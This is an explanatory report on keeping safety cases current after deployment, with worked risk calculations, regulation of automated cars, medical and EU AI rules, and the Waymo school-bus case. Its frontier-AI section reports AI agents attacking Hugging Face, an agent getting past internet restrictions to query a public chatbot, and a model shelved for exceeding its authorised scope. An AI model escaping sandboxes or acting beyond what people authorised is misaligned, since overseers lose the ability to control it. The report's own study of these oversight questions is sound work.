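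*Practical drift* is the gradual loosening of safeguards in daily operation, which raises risk before any accident reveals it. Staff usually don't mean to undermine safety. They make a small change to save time, nothing bad happens, and the change becomes normal. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) compare drift to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is above the limit, and show how to detect it with a safety case.

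Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller keeps it near the runway's centreline. The accident to prevent is an overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. They draw the risk as a *bow tie diagram*, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle, harmful outcomes on the right and protective barriers in between. One cause is water or dirt obscuring the runway markings. A barrier called perception failover should then disengage the neural network. If the aircraft still strays too far from the centreline, emergency braking should stop it. The numbers are illustrative and apply only to taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind.

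Before approval, perception failover passed 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated *integrity*, the probability that it works when needed, is 0.75. The operator then wants to get aircraft off the runway faster and lets the network stay engaged for longer after the position begins to deviate. In the next ten operations the barrier fails four times. A Bayesian update adds these results to the tests:

integrity = (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 0.714

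The four failures are failures to meet the original requirement. Denney and Pai insist that the operator keep counting failures this way even after changing how the barrier works. Otherwise a late disengagement would count as a success, and the records would no longer show the drift.

Each failure also counts as a case of obscured markings, so the estimated probability of obscured markings changes too. Earlier data amounted to 10 cases in 200 operations, or 0.05. Adding 4 cases in 10 operations gives 14 ÷ 210, or 0.067. The model of the safeguards then uses both estimates to calculate a new probability of an overrun. In a further step, the operator tolerates larger deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later and works less often.

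| | As approved | After the first change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of obscured markings | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Integrity of emergency braking | about 0.996 | about 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Probability of an overrun per operation | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | 15 |

(The figure of 0.996 follows from the tenfold rise in the last step.)

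The *risk ratio* is the current probability of the accident divided by the approved probability. After the first change it is 1.49, yet the official risk category is still "low", because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. A manager who looked only at the category would probably approve the change. After both changes, an overrun is 15 times as likely as when the aircraft was approved, but would still happen only about once in 4,200 operations. The operator would have a 79 per cent chance of completing 1,000 operations in these conditions without an overrun. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time and using its slope as an indicator of drift.

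The example's ratios are more useful than its absolute numbers. The example assumes that the approved system meets a target of one overrun per million operations, but the approved probability of an overrun in this situation is 16 per million. The situation makes up a tenth of all operations, so even if it could use the whole allowance, its limit would be 10 per million. The approved system would therefore miss its target even before any loosening.

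The ratio of 1.49 is also less certain than it looks, because its calculation counts the six operations without a failure as six successes of the barrier, although the barrier has to act only when the markings are obscured. If the markings were obscured in only four operations, the barrier failed every time, and the ratio would be about 1.7. If they were obscured in all ten, obscured markings are much more common than the update assumes, and the ratio would be about 2.1. Operators using this method should therefore log how often each barrier had to act, as well as how often it failed.

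Ten operations is also a very small sample. A barrier whose integrity was still 0.75 would have a 22 per cent chance of failing at least four times in ten. Denney and Pai's prototype uses only the average of each estimate, though they plan to include the uncertainty. Including it for the two updated estimates would put the ratio anywhere between about 0.7 and 2.8, so these data can't show that the risk has risen. The indicator they derive for the barrier allows two failures in ten operations, and an unchanged barrier would exceed that 47 per cent of the time. The example shows how to connect an observation to a level of risk, but a real operator would need either more data before acting on the result or a response with few enough drawbacks to justify acting on weak evidence.

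### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An estimate of 0.75 looks the same whether it comes from 32 tests or 32,000. *Subjective logic* keeps the amount of evidence visible by dividing a total of 1 among belief in a claim, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The formula for uncertainty is the one in CUBICS. Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues used these formulas to update a safety argument while a car drives through simulated roadworks. In tests, the car's detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The test images may not represent real roadworks well, so the researchers added some uncertainty based on their own judgement.

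During the drive, software divides the camera frames into windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones in it. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that the claim's evidence is worth 46 observations for it and 2 against. Belief is then 0.92, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.04 each. In the next window, eight frames are good and two are violations. The update has three steps:

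1. Apply the formulas to the window alone. Belief is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17 each.
2. Add the window's counts to the earlier ones. With 54 observations for the claim and 4 against, belief is 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90, disbelief 0.07 and uncertainty 0.03.
3. Apply a penalty that moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the window's disbelief. The simplest such rule moves 17 per cent of the belief. Belief falls to 0.75, disbelief rises to 0.22, and uncertainty stays at 0.03.

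An ordinary Bayesian update would stop after the second step. The penalty makes a large difference:

| | Bayesian update | Update with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the window above | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Windows without violations before belief is back at 0.92 | 2 | 13 |
| Belief if every one of the first 50 windows has one violation | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Herd and Heinemann chose the penalty deliberately, because they consider a violation an urgent sign that the claim may be false, and a stretch without violations only weak evidence that it is true. If the operator had set an alarm for when belief fell below 0.8, the penalised update would trigger it after the first bad window. The Bayesian update would never trigger it, even if every later window also had two violations, because the belief would approach 0.8 but never fall below it.

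The drawback is that the penalised belief no longer corresponds to a rate. With one violation in every window, the detector handles 90 per cent of frames correctly and the Bayesian belief stays at 0.90. The penalised belief falls towards zero, even though the detector isn't getting worse and the rest of the car might cope well with one bad frame in ten. The penalised belief also depends on the order of events. Over two windows with two violations in total, it ends at 0.79 if both come in the first window and at 0.76 if both come in the second. The Bayesian belief is 0.91 in either case.

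The penalised update therefore works as an alarm, while a claim about how often something fails needs the Bayesian update. Herd and Heinemann see their method as a complement to Denney and Pai's. They suggest acting only when a drop in belief lasts for a set number of observations, which would keep the response from switching rapidly on and off.

The example adds test evidence, which counts cones, to driving evidence, which counts frames, and so treats finding one cone and getting through one frame as the same kind of success. Neither kind of update would correct this. The frame counts also depend on ground truth from the simulator, which a real car wouldn't have.

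### Evidence that repeats itself or gets old

Both kinds of update can overreact when observations aren't independent. Suppose a lorry hides most of the cones for one second, while the camera takes ten frames. All ten frames in the window are violations, but they have a single cause. The Bayesian update lowers belief from 0.92 to 0.77, and the penalised update lowers it to 0.13. Counting the episode as one observation would lower the Bayesian belief only to 0.90. Herd and Heinemann assume that separate windows are independent and want to replace this assumption in later work. The four failures on the runway could also have a common cause, such as a puddle that covered the markings one evening. Until better methods exist, counting episodes instead of frames avoids the worst overreactions.

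The same event can also count under two indicators. If a shuttle injures a pedestrian, that is both a close pass and an injury. Herd and Heinemann propose keeping fast leading indicators and slow lagging ones under separate claims to avoid this double counting.

Old evidence, by contrast, makes an update too slow, as it did with the hospital's sequential test. Suppose a barrier has worked on 7,500 of 10,000 occasions when a change in procedure cuts its true integrity from 0.75 to 0.5. After another 100 occasions, the overall estimate has fallen only to 0.7475. Those 100 occasions alone would show the change clearly, with about 50 failures where 25 were expected. The operator should therefore compare recent data alone with the approved baseline, as well as updating the overall estimate.

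Another remedy is to reduce the weight of evidence as it ages. If evidence loses half its weight in a year, the cone detector's 46 observations for the claim and 2 against become 23 and 1. Belief falls from 0.92 to 0.88, uncertainty rises from 0.04 to 0.08, and disbelief hardly changes. This is appropriate because a lack of recent evidence is a reason to doubt the claim but not to think it false. An ordinary average would hardly change, which would hide the loss of evidence. Someone still has to choose how fast evidence ages, and no formula can make that choice. Evidence about braking distances on a dry road may last for years, while evidence about a model's resistance to misuse can become worthless in a day.

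### What software can revise and what people have to revise

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, have automated part of the work for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. They use *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving or disproving that a model of a system meets a specification. For instance, a program called PRISM calculates the probability that the robot ever enters a forbidden zone. Their software runs PRISM whenever an engineer saves a new list of properties to check, then writes a new argument with one claim for each property, supported by PRISM's result. Engineers don't have to copy the results by hand, which avoids copying mistakes.

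In an invented example, the robot makes four moves per mission, and the engineers estimate a probability of 0.001 per move that it strays into a forbidden zone. PRISM would then give a probability of about 0.4 per cent per mission, well below the limit of 1 per cent. After some months, the engineers find 9 such errors in 3,000 logged moves, or 0.003 per move. When they rerun the calculation with the new figure, the result is 1.2 per cent, which is above the limit, so the claim is no longer supported.

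Abeywickrama and colleagues also plan later stages in which each claim would have a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, below which the software would reopen it, and an estimate of the cost of new evidence. After a change, the software would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and the engineers would renew the evidence in order of cost and importance to safety. Software could automatically repeat calculations that need few resources, while people would review the difficult or serious cases.

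Only the stage before deployment has been built so far. The monitors, the confidence scores and the analysis of changes are still only planned. Even in the finished stage, engineers manually link the results of a second verification program and add the labels that later automation would need.

The work divides roughly as follows:

| What has happened | What software can do | What people have to do |
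|---|---|---|
| A repeated test gives a new result | Replace the old result and recheck the limit | Confirm that the test still matches the requirement |
| An indicator exceeds its threshold | Lower confidence, alert the owner, restrict operation | Find the cause |
| The supplier releases a new version | List all the evidence from the old version | Judge which of it still applies |
| An assumption is no longer true | Mark every claim that depends on it | Decide whether a different argument can support those claims |
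| A new kind of accident occurs | Record it | Add the hazard, its requirements and a new branch of the argument |

The automatically written argument for the robot shows why the last two rows need people. It lists the verified properties but includes no reason why they would be enough to make the robot safe. If the robot tipped over on a loose cable, no calculation would fail, because the model contains no cables. Automation can also make such a gap harder to notice, since a screen of recently renewed green claims looks more trustworthy than an old document.

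Very little of this is in daily use. A survey by Carmen Cârlan and Barbara Gallina, which Abeywickrama and colleagues cite, found that maintaining safety cases was still largely manual, expensive and prone to errors. Methods for tracing the effects of a change tended to overestimate them, so engineers would have to recheck claims that were still sound. Denney and Pai have a preliminary tool that imports live data and colours each indicator green or red, but they acknowledge that using their method in practice would mean fitting it into aviation's existing safety management systems. Herd and Heinemann have used theirs only in a simulator. None of these projects has shown that a dynamic safety case prevented an accident or helped a company notice a danger sooner. For now, the argument for dynamic safety cases is that it is hard to defend leaving known errors in the document until the next review.

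### Safety cases for frontier models after release

Developers of frontier AI models would have to revise their safety cases more often than aircraft operators, because people keep discovering new things that a released model can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends such cases but leaves open when and how developers should update them after deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, judge frontier safety cases by the established practice of older industries, in which assurance continues after release. (Habli is one of the three people who proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015.)

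In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case management system. It combines safety indicators with *checkable safety arguments*, which refer directly to records of the system, so software can test whether the argument and the records still agree. They demonstrated the idea on an argument that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a typical company network (the details are invented). As evidence, the model failed in all 40 attempts, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. The developer could attach three rules to this evidence:

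- The version tested must be the version on sale.
- Customers must not be able to give the model more steps than the test allowed.
- No outside researcher may have reported a success.

If the product team raises the limit for customers to 1,000 steps, software can mark the evidence as insufficient the same day, even though nobody has changed the model. Someone then has to repeat the test or restore the old limit. These rules suit misuse better than the updates for the aircraft and the cones because they check the conditions of the evidence without using failure rates. The developer sees few attacks, and even if 40 attempts all failed, the success rate could still be as high as 7.5 per cent by the rule of three.

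Lee and colleagues build on this system and want outsiders to have access to it. In their plan, the developer's software updates the safety case after each round of tests, a regulator or accredited body uses a separate program to check it, and a shared registry stores the approved versions. An auditor could then see which claims the developer had weakened or dropped between versions.

A single incident can also invalidate a safety argument even when no indicator had shown a problem with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, which is meant to isolate a model from the outside world. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. It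 needed a different argument that would still hold if the sandbox failed, rather than the same argument with less confidence in the sandbox.

OpenAI now wants safety cases for training as well as for release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores given to its actions. The paper calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

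Several of OpenAI's guidelines would help keep a safety case up to date. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as producing training data or grading other models. This is another example of the ripple effect, because a fault in one model can undermine the evidence for its successors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal to store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them later, which would protect the data used to revise the safety case.

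The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, though, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced a safety case process and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. These reviews are set points for revising the safety case, but they don't show whether OpenAI has linked individual claims in it to live data, as the 2015 proposal would require.

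In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the guidelines but thinks that even following all of them wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This would make updating the safety case much easier, since attempts are probably far more common than successes, just as close passes are more common than injuries.

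Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects developers under commercial pressure to continue dangerously with a stamp of approval. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, sees a difficulty earlier in the process, when engineers decide what belongs to the system and in which conditions they will assure it. They may draw this boundary so narrowly that they overlook risks that are their responsibility, or so widely that they become responsible for risks they can't control. The boundary is hard to locate for a model that can write programs and contact other computers.

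These objections limit what updating can achieve. Denney and Pai can calculate a risk ratio only because somebody approved a baseline, and no developer has a credible baseline for the probability that a model escapes human control. Narrower claims are easier to keep up to date. For example, one log entry can refute the claim that no agent in training can reach the internet. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models.

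## Approving changes, reporting incidents and withdrawing a system

Few decisions about a running system are as clear as OpenAI's decision to pause its training because of one log entry. Usually somebody wants to install an update, and somebody else has to decide whether the safety case will still cover the system afterwards. They need to know what changed, which claims depend on it, which tests to repeat, who approves the update, how it reaches the fleet and what would reverse it. Regulators check some of the answers and leave the rest to the developer.

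### Working through one change

*Change impact analysis* means tracing a change to every claim that depends on it. Boeing failed to complete such a trace for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The original design limited each movement to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed, but the safety analysis that Boeing had sent to the Federal Aviation Administration still listed 0.6, as The Seattle Times reported in March 2019. The judgement that pilots could cope with a false activation depended on that number. A faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

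Suppose the town's supplier retrains the shuttles' detector on pictures of pedestrians in winter clothing. The record for the school crossing expires with any change to the detection model, so the town has to decide again. Its change record might read as follows (an illustration):

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The detector's weights; not the cameras, the monitor or the braking code |
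| Which claims depend on it? | At most 10⁻⁶ detection failures per hour; at most 1 per cent of them shared with the monitor; at most 10⁻⁵ needless hard stops per hour; the shuttle reacts in time |
| Which tests must the supplier repeat? | Replays of recorded trips, with separate results for children, fog and winter clothing; the detector's delay; the staged failures for the monitor |
| Which results still apply? | Braking distances on dry and wet roads |
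| Who approves? | A safety engineer from outside the detector team recommends; the director of operations signs |
| How does it reach the fleet? | Four weeks in shadow mode, eight weeks on 5 shuttles, then all 50 |
| What reverses it? | Any contact with a pedestrian, or one needless hard stop during the eight weeks |

The detector's delay is on the list because the robot cell's security patch made the cell unsafe without changing the detector's accuracy. The supplier also has to repeat the monitor's tests, even though the monitor hasn't changed, because the new detector may fail in different situations.

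Eight weeks on five shuttles is too short to show that the rate of needless stops is within the limit. It amounts to about 3,000 hours, so by the rule of three a clean record rules out only rates above one needless stop per 1,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit. The trigger is better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out. At the allowed rate, the chance of even one needless stop in 3,000 hours is 3 per cent, so a single one is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

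Starting with a few vehicles helps mainly because people take time to react. Suppose the new version brakes needlessly once per 1,000 hours, and the engineers need a week to notice and review the first needless stop. They would expect about four more stops in that week if all 50 shuttles had the new version, but only 0.4 if five did. If they could undo the update at the first stop, they would expect one stop with either number of shuttles. An operator that reviews events within a day can therefore use shorter stages. Shorter stages would help the town, because twelve weeks of trials would take up almost all of the three months before the next update.

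Going back to the old version is not always safe either. It still has the fault that the supplier wanted to fix, and it may have a security flaw that the new version closed. If the problem comes from a change on the street rather than the update, the old version will have it too. The plan should therefore specify a restricted way of operating, such as a lower speed, for when neither version is safe enough.

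Small changes can also add up. If the town compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a 5 per cent rise in risk each time, ten updates can raise the risk by 63 per cent. Someone therefore has to compare every version with the one the town originally accepted.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two related sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

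Neither text changed the law immediately. Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it only on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, had expected both texts to enter into force in about a month. The other text needs a decision in each country. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, a country that can't incorporate the rules must give its reasons in writing. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. China is further along, with national rules that are based on the draft but more detailed.

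The manufacturer must submit a safety case and run a safety management system from development to the end of service, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company. It must monitor its vehicles on the road, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use what it learns to update the hazards it has identified. The vehicles must record safety data. The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

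The general standard requires the absence of "unreasonable risk" and driving at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human. Neither requirement has a numerical threshold. Under one proposal for the official guidance, manufacturers would explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver, and no single approach would be presumed better than another. SAE, the engineering society, proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk", which is circular. Engineers therefore still have to choose a risk acceptance criterion to decide when to withdraw a fleet.

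Reporting requirements are also in dispute. The January draft distinguished "critical" from "significant" occurrences, partly by whether anyone needed medical attention and whether the vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that medical attention could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a trivial bump can break a sensor and leave an automated car needing a tow. Both objections are fair, but neither test covers near misses, such as a car driving through a group of children without touching any of them.

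A proposal on continuous improvement would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but would not require a correction each time. This is sensible because each correction is another change whose effects someone must trace. However, when a manufacturer decides not to correct anything, its written reason is as important as a repair would be.

Governments are already working on the gaps. The European Commission wants an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, like the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco. The United Kingdom has listed requirements that have no specified assessment method, and has asked what a vehicle should do when remote support does not arrive. Japan has raised concerns about *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model handles every step from perception to decision. GlobalAutoRegs summarises these concerns as limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility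 and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Change impact analysis is also harder for these systems, because retraining the only component calls every claim about driving into question at once.

The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through an audited management system that covers data, testing and change control, so that manufacturers would not need new approval for each model update. This would let urgent corrections reach vehicles sooner, but the authority would approve how a company makes decisions and seldom see the decisions themselves. UN Regulation 156, which already governs software updates, takes a middle course by requiring the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects what the authority approved and to go back to the authority if it does. The guidance that should settle many of these questions could be adopted in March 2027.

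### Approving medical changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device seek approval for future changes along with the device itself. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes and how the maker will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. For any other change, the maker must judge whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, apply again.

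In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of intensive-care software that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects at least as many unstable patients. The maker can release such a version without returning to the FDA. If retraining also enabled the software to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, doctors might welcome the change, but the maker would have to return to the FDA because the plan didn't include it.

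Advance approval is only as reliable as the test in the plan. If a new version must detect at least 90 per cent of 400 unstable patients, a version that truly detects 88 per cent has about a one in eight chance of passing. If the maker tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly three in four. Testing the versions on the same patients would give similar results and so lower this chance, but the plan should still limit how often the maker may reuse those patients.

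### The EU AI Act after release

The EU's version of the same idea is the *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not foresee in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined beforehand and documented do not count as substantial modifications. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties.

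Under *post-market monitoring*, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, within ten days if somebody has died, and within two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. These duties cover high-risk systems, so in practice they don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, the dates in the Omnibus.

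For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It also decides what goes into the plan for future changes and later judges whether the plan covered a given change. No outsider has to review either decision unless an authority asks, whereas the FDA reviews the plan before changes are made under it.

| Regime | When a change goes back to an outside body | Must the developer report a near miss? | What the developer decides |
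|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | When it affects what the authority approved | Depends on how authorities read "occurrence" | Risk criterion, indicators, alarm thresholds |
| FDA | When it is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, if a repeat of the malfunction would probably cause death or serious injury | Which changes to plan for, and which others are significant |
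| EU AI Act | When it is a substantial modification and the system needs an outside assessor | Not as a serious incident, which requires actual harm | For most Annex III uses, the whole assessment |
| US federal rules for automated cars | No approval before release | Not under the crash-reporting order | Nearly everything until the regulator suspects a defect |

NHTSA's crash-reporting order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. In 2026 the agency asked to continue the reporting for three more years, with lighter requirements focused on safety-critical information. It is also collecting comments until July 2027 for voluntary guidance on safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment.

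### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. From August 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. None of the incidents below involved a collision, so the crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report them.

| Date | What happened | How it came to light | Claim that it contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
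| 22 September 2025 | In Atlanta, a driverless car stopped beside a bus, then drove around its front while pupils were getting off | A video in the media | Waymo's cars stay stopped for a bus whose signals are out |
| August to 20 November | Cars passed stopped buses 19 times in Austin | Cameras on the buses | The Atlanta case was a rare combination of circumstances |
| November | Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had announced updates | The same cameras | The updates solved the problem |
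| Late November to late January 2026 | The total in Austin reached 24 | The same cameras | The repair in the recall solved the problem |

Waymo said that in Atlanta the bus had partly blocked a driveway and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from its angle. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding two million a week, NHTSA inferred in its opening document that similar incidents had probably happened before, and Austin soon confirmed this.

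Waymo's cars record what they see, so the company must in some sense have had its own indicator, but it has not published how often its cars passed the buses they encountered. Common measures of dangerous driving, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to a collision, would have missed the problem, because a car that passes a stopped bus on an empty street looks safe on both. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 found that these two measures separate crashes from normal driving fairly well, with scores of 0.88 and 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

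On 20 November the school district sent Waymo a letter listing the 19 incidents and asking the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until they complied with the law. Waymo declined. The district could only ask, since Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions, with answers due on 20 January.

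Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December. All of them had received the corrected software by 17 November, so the recall recorded a repair that the company already considered finished. In mid-December the district lined up buses in a car park so that Waymo could record their lights and stop arms, as Wired later reported, but more violations followed.

The 19 incidents happened over about 13 school weeks, or one and a half a week. The five later ones happened over five or six school weeks, not counting the holidays. If the repair had made no difference, we would expect about eight in that time, with a one in five chance of five or fewer. The later incidents show that the repair was incomplete. It may have helped, particularly if Waymo was running more cars by then, but these figures can't show that it did.

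One of the later incidents had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. According to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of NHTSA, a car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. No update to the detector would have prevented this. An impact analysis that started from the claim "the car stays stopped" would have included the remote assistants, but one that started from the faulty software could easily omit them.

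In its defence, Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week and handle them better than people do, and human drivers in Austin do pass stopped buses thousands of times a year. The district's police replied that 98 per cent of drivers who receive one ticket never receive a second, while Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since its fleet meets far more buses than any one person. A better comparison would use violations per encounter for Waymo and for human drivers, but neither side has published those figures.

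Even a favourable figure would satisfy only a rule that compares the cars with human drivers. The new UN rules also require an automated car to obey traffic law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that obeying traffic law can't serve as an objective American standard, because the laws differ between states and often call for judgement. School-bus laws do differ, for instance on divided roads, but they leave little to judgement on an ordinary street when the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

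The case for restricting the cars was strongest in November, when Waymo's only new safeguard was the update and the cameras had just shown it failing. Keeping the cars off the road for eight hours of every school day would have been costly, but Waymo could have avoided streets with bus stops at those times. It could also have made the cars wait behind any stopped school bus until it moved, though they would sometimes have waited behind an empty bus. There is no public sign that Waymo adopted either restriction while it tested the repair.

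The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. The same day, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. NHTSA opened another evaluation to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school. This evaluation concerns a separate claim, because a car can obey every bus signal and still drive too fast near children.

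### When AI developers stop

OpenAI restricted its own work much more widely after its agent got past the internet controls on 20 September 2026. It stopped the training run and then, as the Press Trust of India reported, paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A week later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised in internal tests.

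Both decisions fit the pattern of a good safety case, in which operation stops when an observation contradicts a claim, and stays stopped until there is a better argument. The condition for restarting is weaker. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That doesn't specify a test, and the company that loses money during the pause decides when it is confident enough. A firmer condition (invented here) would be that an outside team with full access spends 1,000 hours trying to get a message out of the training environment and fails.

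A developer can also change its rule for stopping. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is defensible, since a pause by one company may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But it means that outsiders should not base a safety argument on a developer's voluntary promise to stop.

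### Independent oversight or self-assessment

Self-assessment has advantages because the developer has the logs, understands the design and can act the same day. An outside auditor arrives later, costs money and may know less. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that third parties have the technical capacity to judge automated driving across complex situations, and adds that reviewing a company's processes does not set a minimum level of safety. The Nimrod is one example that supports the Alliance's view, because its independent adviser backed a bad safety case without checking it properly.

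Cost matters most for small suppliers. In one paper, the United Kingdom suggested approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that one audit could serve several carmakers. It also warned that suppliers might then withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

Self-assessment creates an incentive to leave things out. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about its San Francisco crash, which omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Most under-reporting is less deliberate. An engineer who has to choose between "significant" and "not significant" knows that "not significant" means less work, and a company that reports more incidents looks worse than one that reports fewer.

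In Austin, outsiders found the problem by counting incidents recorded by cameras on school buses, which didn't require understanding the software. But the school district couldn't tell why the cars moved off, and relied on Waymo, and later on investigators with the power to demand records, to find out. This suggests that the developer should run the tests and diagnose faults, while someone else should have the authority to impose a restriction and a source of data that the developer doesn't control. Most places have no such data, because few school districts, and hardly any hospitals or customers of AI companies, have equipment that independently records a system's mistakes.

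Reporting can improve without more auditors. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes. They have a reason to use it because NASA doesn't license pilots, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for remote assistants and test engineers would probably reveal near misses that are missing from a company's official count. It would work less well for companies themselves, because a company can't report anonymously if it is the only one running driverless cars in a city.
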